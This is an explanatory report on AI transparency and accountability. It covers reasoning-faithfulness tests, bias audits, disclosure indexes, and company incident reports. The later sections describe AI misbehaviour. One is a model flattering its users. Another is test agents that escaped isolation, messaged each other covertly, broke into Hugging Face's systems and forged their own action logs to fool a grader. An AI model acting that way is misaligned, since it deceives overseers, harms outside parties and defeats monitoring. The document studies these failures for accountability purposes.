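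This is good evidence that the written steps often affect the model's answer, but it doesn't contradict the hint test. When the bank wrote "Your income was too low" in its refusal letter, it gave a real factor but left out the postcode. Likewise, a model's answer can depend on every step it writes down even though those steps omit what the applicant most needs to know.

Zaman and Srivastava also let each model answer repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that Google's small Gemma model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90 per cent. They take such increases over a single attempt as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. But some of the increase comes simply from having more attempts. A hypothetical model that mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of attempts will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89 per cent of the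 time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A developer can easily run the model 16 times and read all the results, while a user normally gets one. Extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was a data tag or a black square next to an option.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, makes a stronger case for written reasoning. A model can follow the hint "the professor says C" without writing anything down. But if the hint is that the number of the right option is the remainder when 7 × 13 is divided by 4, a model that can't do the calculation without writing it out has to put 91 and a remainder of 3 in its reasoning, where anyone can see them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that when a model needed its reasoning to use a hint, the text almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect this. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable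 when being unfaithful requires* reports a similar pattern in 11 models from six families, which often followed simple hints without saying so but rarely did this when the hints required computation.

METR's argument is convincing for complicated misbehaviour, such as planning a break-in over many steps, but less reassuring about discrimination. A name or a postcode, like the professor's opinion, can change a decision without any calculation, so it may never appear in the written reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore be worst at revealing the influences that matter most to a refused applicant.

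### What readers make of the text

Even a text that contains the right information may mislead its readers. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They took reasoning about school arithmetic from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, removed one sentence at a time and had the model write the next part again. If a later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the removed one.

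Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each with one right sentence among four. On average they got 29 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody reached 50 per cent, and neither experience with AI nor more time per question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40 per cent of the time.

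In one question about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" affected this later one. Most readers would probably look for an earlier sentence that gives the distance, but removing that sentence made no difference, presumably because the original question also gives the distance.

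The task in this experiment was harder than the one most readers of an explanation face. They usually want to know why the model reached its conclusion, not why it wrote a particular sentence along the way. People might do much better at spotting a reference to leaked grading code. Still, the result is a reason for caution about giving a judge a page of reasoning without further explanation, because a reader can form a clear but mistaken idea of which step mattered.

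### What a developer can infer

A suspicious statement in an AI system's reasoning is a good lead. For example, METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. Developers still have to test such leads, as the AI investigator in *AuditBench* did when it succeeded.

The absence of a suspicious statement is much weaker evidence than the presence of one, and a correct answer doesn't make it stronger. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found only a weak or inconsistent link between faithful reasoning and correct answers. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked inside five small open models and found that concepts that helped produce an answer didn't always appear in the text. Training can also make a model's stated reasoning less informative, so a good result for one version may not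 hold for the next.

The developer of a loan-screening model should test it on pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, even if the model's stated reasoning attributes its decisions to income. If changing the postcode changes 30 out of 300 decisions and the reasoning never mentions an address, some decisions depend on postcode and the reasoning omits this. Fixing the decisions is more urgent than fixing the reasoning, because accurate reasoning would not stop the model from rejecting people for their postcode.

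Repairing the reasoning is harder to verify. Zaman and Srivastava warn that training for a better score on the hint test may produce models that mention hints more often without reporting what decided the answer. The developer could check for this by adapting Mehta's trials without hints, including applications in which the address has no effect on the decision and counting how often the retrained model cites the address as a reason anyway.

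## What companies did after their results were published

None of the experiments so far involved a company with its reputation at stake. Evidence about real companies comes from cases where somebody published results about them and researchers later checked what had changed.

### Gender Shades and the retest

The best-known case is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, that guess from a photo whether someone is male or female. Software developers pay to use these programs in their own apps, so Buolamwini and Gebru could test them as any customer could, without seeing the code.

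Some standard collections of test photos were more than three quarters male, and in some, up to 95 per cent of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photos of members of parliament. About 45 per cent were women and 46 per cent had darker skin. They counted errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.2 per cent would have hidden the fact that its program misclassified more than 20 per cent of darker-skinned women.

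The researchers ran the test in May 2017 and sent the paper, without company names, to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii on 19 December. The New York Times reported the results with names on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at a conference on 24 February. Computer security researchers similarly tell a company about a weakness before making it public, so that it has time to respond. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, the day before the conference. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months to release theirs.

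*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test with the same photos on 21 August 2018 and added two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and a small company called Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference in error rate between the groups each program handled worst and best.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 (%) | Overall error, August 2018 (%) | Gap, May 2017 (points) | Gap, August 2018 (points) |
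|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6 | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7 | not tested | 31.4 |

At the three companies in the first audit, the error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In August 2018, the rate was 31.37 per cent at Amazon and 22.50 per cent at Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. All five companies' programs still did worst on darker-skinned women, and IBM's still misclassified about 17 per cent of them.

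### Whether publication caused the improvement

IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which supports the claim that it prompted the repairs. Errors also fell most for the group the audit had drawn attention to, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the error on lighter-skinned men was already close to zero and could hardly fall further.

But only three companies were named, and they were not chosen at random. They might have released better versions in 2018 anyway. Amazon and Kairos are meant to show what happens to companies that aren't named, but nobody had tested them in 2017. If Kairos misclassified 40 per cent of darker-skinned women in May 2017, for example, then it improved by 17.5 percentage points without being in the audit, almost exactly as much as IBM. Kairos would then have started out worse than all three named companies,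 which is not very likely but is possible.

Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because it was promoting its product to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, but its product still had a high error rate six months after the news broke. Perhaps companies make quick repairs only when the press names them, or perhaps a small company just needs longer.

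The companies may also have improved on this test without improving as much on other faces. They never received the photos, but the paper contained enough detail to rebuild the collection, and IBM built its own version. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent on darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97 per cent in the retest, but it had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99 per cent confidence.

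A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), offers some reassurance. It used a different set of faces to test Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai. Audits had already named Microsoft and Amazon, and both had released new versions in response. Amazon's response is useful evidence because Amazon was one of the comparison companies in 2018. Clarifai, which had never faced a public audit of this task, had notably larger gaps between groups. But nobody had an earlier figure for Clarifai, so the audit can't show whether its gaps had changed.

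Publication very probably led companies to make these repairs sooner, though the figures can't show how much sooner. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) still cites the retest as showing that public evaluations "can prompt meaningful changes", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim than "can".

### Error rates without reasons

Gender Shades reported how often the companies' programs failed and for whom, but not why. IBM and Microsoft pointed to their training data, and outsiders never learned exactly what either company had changed. The public could therefore put pressure on the companies without knowing the cause of the failures, which the companies could find themselves when they made repairs.

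This case was unusually easy, however. Each photo has an answer that the test counts as right, so nobody could argue about what an error was. The repair also improved the product for customers in general, lowering the overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 points. A bank may lose money by removing the postcode from its credit score, so it might resist much longer.

The companies also fixed only what the audit had measured. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on a task the audit had not covered, checking whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. IBM tried to collect more varied faces, but it took photos from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

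The larger consequences came in June 2020, during the protests over racial equity in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to the police until there was a federal law governing it. Campaigners and politicians had been citing Gender Shades for two years by then, but the protests were the more immediate cause.

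### An index of what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about their foundation models, not how well the models work. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models on which other products, such as chatbots, are built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's third edition.

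A company can earn one point for each of 100 indicators. In 2025, 34 of them covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 covered its use after release. For example, a company gets one point for disclosing how much energy the final training run used and another for disclosing its whistleblower protection policy. Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreement. The company then sees its draft score and can correct it or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points in 2025.

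| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |
| Who prepared the reports | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The rise from 2023 to 2024 partly reflects a change of method. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information. In 2024, they asked companies to write reports, which could include information the companies hadn't published before. On average, each company disclosed new information relevant to 16.6 indicators, which means much of the rise reflects real disclosure prompted by the Index. Some of this information was fairly minor, though, such as several companies' statements that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

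### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but it is hard to compare with the earlier average because the researchers had made the test harder. Companies could previously earn a point for describing a language model's abilities in terms too general to be useful, such as "text generation". Now they have to list the abilities they specifically trained for. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so a company could disclose exactly what it had the year before and still lose points.

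The mix of companies also changed. Five companies from 2024 dropped out, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and all scored below average. Without these four, the 2025 average is about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the fall in the average.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged about 25. Writing the report probably raises a company's score, because companies know things that outsiders can't find. But companies that care about openness are also more likely to agree to write one. Anthropic didn't submit a report and still scored 46, more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Meta, all of which submitted one.

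The fairest comparison is between companies that wrote their own reports in both years. Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. All four were scored on the harder indicators, so the indicators alone don't easily explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon. Mistral lost 37 points, but its fall is harder to interpret because the researchers wrote its report in 2025. IBM's score rose to 95, higher than any company's score in 2024.

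Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, AI21 Labs published figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), is therefore right about several companies, but the 17-point drop makes the decline look bigger than it was.

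### Why large companies score in the middle

Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between about 30 and 46. These five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest the five scored similarly because large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

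This is a plausible guess. It also suggests that customers don't treat silence as bad news as much as the theory assumes. If they did, the companies in the middle would keep publishing to get ahead of each other. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. These customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products, so they have more reason to ask questions. However, Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

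Some disclosures carry a legal risk. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and companies earned on average only 15 per cent of the points for describing what is in that data. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely, whereas good results on ability tests help sell the model. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of their model's abilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results with the model. Only three published evidence on whether their safety measures worked.

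Outsiders can rarely check what companies publish. Two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their ability tests, and one did so for its risk tests. No company disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the questions can do well on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe or accurate, because a company earns the same point for publishing a bad test result as a good one. The Index can show that public ranking leads companies to disclose more, as it did in 2024, but not that it leads them to fix anything. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers the models that companies considered their most important in May 2025.

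### What model cards contain, and what adding them did

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111, or about 43 per cent, had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of all downloads.

The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

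| Section | All 32,111 cards (%) | 100 most downloaded models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

In model cards, developers describe how they made the model much more often than where it fails. The share of cards with a section on limitations was also falling. Few cards had a section on environmental impact, and software that builds the model and writes part of the card automatically appears to have produced 542 of those 639 sections. This suggests that developers disclose more when it takes less effort. A tool that tested the model on different groups of people and added the results to the card might therefore increase disclosure more than appeals to developers' sense of duty.

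*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later checked 100 cards from the same website and found evaluation figures in more than 90 per cent of them. It used a much smaller sample and judged the cards differently, so this isn't good evidence of a trend. More than 80 per cent of the cards contained nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. Readers will therefore seldom learn from a card why a model made a mistake.

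Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. A member of the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words, spending about 40 minutes on each. They uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they picked 92 similar models at random and left them alone. Then they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads.

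In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 per cent), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for the comparison models, so the cards made no visible difference. The mixed result is more likely due to having too few models, only 42, when downloads vary a lot than to the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday.

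If the effect is real, it gives developers a commercial reason to spend 40 minutes on a card. But the experiment measured downloads, not whether people used the models more sensibly. It also couldn't show whether writing a card leads developers to notice and fix faults, because the developers didn't write these cards.

### New York City's hiring law

Hugging Face encourages but doesn't require developers to write model cards. New York City made disclosure mandatory for employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required them to have an independent auditor test the software every year for differences by race and sex, post a summary of the results on a website, and tell applicants that they use the software.

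The audit calculates impact ratios. If the software lets through 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb and may look for discrimination when a ratio falls below it. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it posts the figure.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After following up with employers by email, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse jobs.

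The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers software only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two companies can therefore use the same program and only one of them may have to publish an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the emails said it didn't. Outsiders can't check this, so they can't tell from a missing report whether an employer broke the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

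The reports employers did post looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the programs on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the students began their search. The employer didn't reply when the researchers asked about the report.

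Employers can save money by not publishing their audits. The fine is at most 1,500 dollars per violation per day, or 547,500 dollars a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A higher fine would give employers more reason to publish. So would a rule protecting them from lawsuits based on published audits, though it would take evidence away from applicants.

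The law also puts the duty on employers, although only the companies that build the software could repair it. Employers and their auditors usually can't see the training data or how the program works. In Gender Shades, outsiders chose the test, ran it on competing products and published every result under the developers' names. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and posts the report somewhere on its own website. Nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there is no central register for comparing one program with another, or this year's ratios with last year's.

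Enforcement was weak as well. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The auditors also found at least 17 possible problems in the published audits of 32 companies, which the department had already checked and found only one problem in.

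Even when employers had published something, defects went unnoticed because the body responsible for checking didn't look closely. In Bovens's terms, the employers gave an account but the forum hardly questioned it.

This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells employers and other businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, though it is about the department's work in general, not this law in particular. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such software affects employees. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department agreed to interview employers and have them demonstrate their software where appropriate. If it does this with employers that have posted nothing, it could find out how many were right that the law didn't apply to them.

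## What AI companies explained after failures and what they changed

The audits of face programs and hiring software produced error rates and ratios but did not show what caused them. After a failure, the company responsible sometimes explains the causes in an incident report. Four failures from 2025 and 2026 led to unusually detailed reports. For each one, this section covers who wrote the explanation, what outsiders could check, what the organisation changed and whether anyone tested the change.

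### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, some for very personal advice.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described how the company trains and tests its updates. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the first explanation as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

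To train a chatbot, OpenAI has it write answers, rates each answer with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This and other changes had each looked useful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

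In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer has the higher total, 7.7 to 6.3, when users' ratings count for a tenth of the score. Raising their share to four tenths puts the flattering answer ahead, 7.2 to 6.8, so training makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

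The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether users liked the answers. The expert testers were a more independent check, but the company overruled them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized a problem. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Because the rollback removed all the changes at once, OpenAI couldn't tell from it which of them had caused the sycophancy. It could have tested the effect of the thumbs ratings by training a version without them and comparing it with the withdrawn one. OpenAI reported no such experiment, and it appropriately called its explanation an "early assessment".

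The first account explains the model's behaviour. Only the second also gives an account of the actor's conduct, in Bovens's terms, because OpenAI admitted in it that its own testers had noticed something and that it had released the model anyway. Users had seen the flattery for themselves, but they had to take OpenAI's word for what happened before the release.

OpenAI also made a number of promises on 2 May. Outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

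| What OpenAI promised | What outsiders could look for |
|---|---|
| Block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the figures look good | A delay that OpenAI announces |
| Add tests for sycophancy to the release process | Scores in the documents that accompany new models |
| Give more weight to testers' impressions | Nothing, unless OpenAI publishes its internal decisions |
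| Let volunteers try some versions early | Invitations to users |
| Improve automatic tests and A/B tests | Descriptions of the new tests |
| Announce even small updates and describe their known limits | Release notes |

The promise to listen to testers would do most to prevent a repeat of the April mistake, but it is the hardest to check. If testers have doubts again and OpenAI releases the model anyway, the public will probably find out only if something goes wrong. OpenAI promised early trials only "in some cases", so it could skip them for any particular model without breaking that promise. Release notes are easy to check, but a company can describe an update accurately and still be wrong to release it.

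### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

The first fault sent some messages to servers meant for very long texts. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

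The third fault came from a repair based on a mistaken diagnosis. To write text, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one of the likelier ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that on one type of chip the likeliest word was sometimes dropped from consideration, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote this part of the program and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also hidden a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the likeliest words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. After the change, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

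These causes lay outside the model, so reading Claude's stated reasoning or its internals would have been a poor way to find them. Anthropic's usual tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules that most users would probably approve of also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't sent in as feedback. The engineers therefore lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

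Anthropic wrote this report itself, but outsiders could check more of it than they could of OpenAI's account. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's public status page, gives the date and time of each announcement during the investigation. Anthropic also sent a short program that reproduced the fast method's fault to the engineers who had developed the method, so people outside the company could confirm that part of the explanation. Customers had no comparable way to check Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

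Anthropic corrected the routing, undid the other two changes and replaced the fast method with an exact one. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Customers can easily see whether the Thai characters are gone, but they can't easily tell whether the new tests would catch the next fault. The company said it had developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, but it gave no figures.

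A company probably finds it easier to be frank about a failure like a routing fault than about overruling its own testers. A customer or a court would hold overruling testers against the company more, because it looks like bad judgement rather than bad luck.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a long technical report on the incident and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

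The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service and to reach the internet through it. They then used login details that other people had accidentally exposed, along with security weaknesses at Hugging Face, to break into Hugging Face's systems and obtain some private data. Nobody had told them to do this. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

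OpenAI identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These seemingly impossible tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

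OpenAI also tested the effect of the missing safeguards. When it gave agents the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, their tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than a hundredth of its previous level. OpenAI described the experiments as preliminary, but they are better evidence than the sycophancy reports offered, because OpenAI changed the conditions and measured the result.

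OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates come from both of its accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | After the shared service breaks down, staff find that someone has taken control of it, and start to repair it |
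| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own systems and connects it with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

The alert of 27 June appears in the technical report but not in the shorter post. Staff linked that alert to agents using an improvised message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the breakdown still didn't know the board existed. The problem was therefore partly poor communication within the company, and better tools for reading a model's internals wouldn't have solved it.

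Journalists quickly reported the admission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) appeared on the day of the report and opened with the missed warnings. The admission could also cost OpenAI money, because California has sued it over the incident.

The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The first complaint is a little unfair, because the shorter post quotes the models at length. The second is more serious, because OpenAI recorded the advice to let the test continue on 27 June but didn't explain why the staff thought this was safe. Anyone judging whether the company had been careless, or writing better instructions for on-call staff, would need that explanation.

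### What METR was given

OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings and gave access to outside investigators who published under their own name. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

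The evidence improved because METR could object to it. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, some of which they already had. METR could also check whether its collection was complete, which readers of OpenAI's own report cannot do. It picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

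OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed to answer seven questions about the agents and the test. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. METR therefore didn't examine the warning in late May or test any of the changes OpenAI promised.

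OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to describe the terms in general and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without disclosing it. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in the places METR marked. In one of those places, OpenAI removed information about how it had trained and used the main research model. OpenAI withheld this to protect its intellectual property, but other developers would need it to find out whether their own training produces the same behaviour.

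METR depends on companies to give it access, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They acknowledged that this affected their judgement while drafting and editing, but said they stood by their conclusions.

METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. The model made errors, such as reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, although they noticed no case of it.

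### What METR found that OpenAI had not said

METR estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's post describes a "swarm" but gives neither number.

METR also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which OpenAI's post doesn't mention. The agents' reasoning showed that they expected an automatic grader to check these records to see whether they had solved each task in the intended way. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied expressed clear interest in altering the records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent succeeded in making the record show a different command from the one the computer had run. All the cases METR found were small trials, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to detect.

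Courts and engineers both rely on such records. Automatic logs can remedy the unreliable records that users of coding agents complained about only if the agent can't change them, because otherwise they aren't good evidence. A developer that learned only of the break-in might improve the barriers around its test computers without protecting the logs.

METR and OpenAI also emphasized different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI called the attempt to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Many had already obtained the answers by cheating, but their reasoning showed that they expected the grader to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's post also covers this, and adds that its version of the grader didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

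Which fixes would work depends on the agent's motive. Hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and is looking for a way to get it accepted. Letting agents report that a task is impossible, and rewarding them for doing so, would address both motives.

The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. One wrote "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and METR found no sign that agents wanted to falsify their reasoning as well as their actions. This fits METR's earlier argument that models have to write down the steps of complicated misbehaviour. But METR saw the unedited reasoning, and an outsider who could read only the agents' final answers would have learned much less.

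Some readers blamed OpenAI for the narrow terms. A comment on an online copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, calls for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and for a law requiring it after severe incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a fuller investigation should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the causes. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner.

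### What OpenAI had changed by November

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. It also said it would isolate its test computers better, monitor agents' reasoning more widely, train models to stop when a task is impossible, and make clear who can halt a test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a very serious alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses what happened on 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

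OpenAI reported progress on several of these points in the autumn. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a September procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected incident. OpenAI promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reward signals. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company's strongest models had attacked the new containment to look for weaknesses.

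In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI jobs, which matches a promise from August. It then published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline, automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

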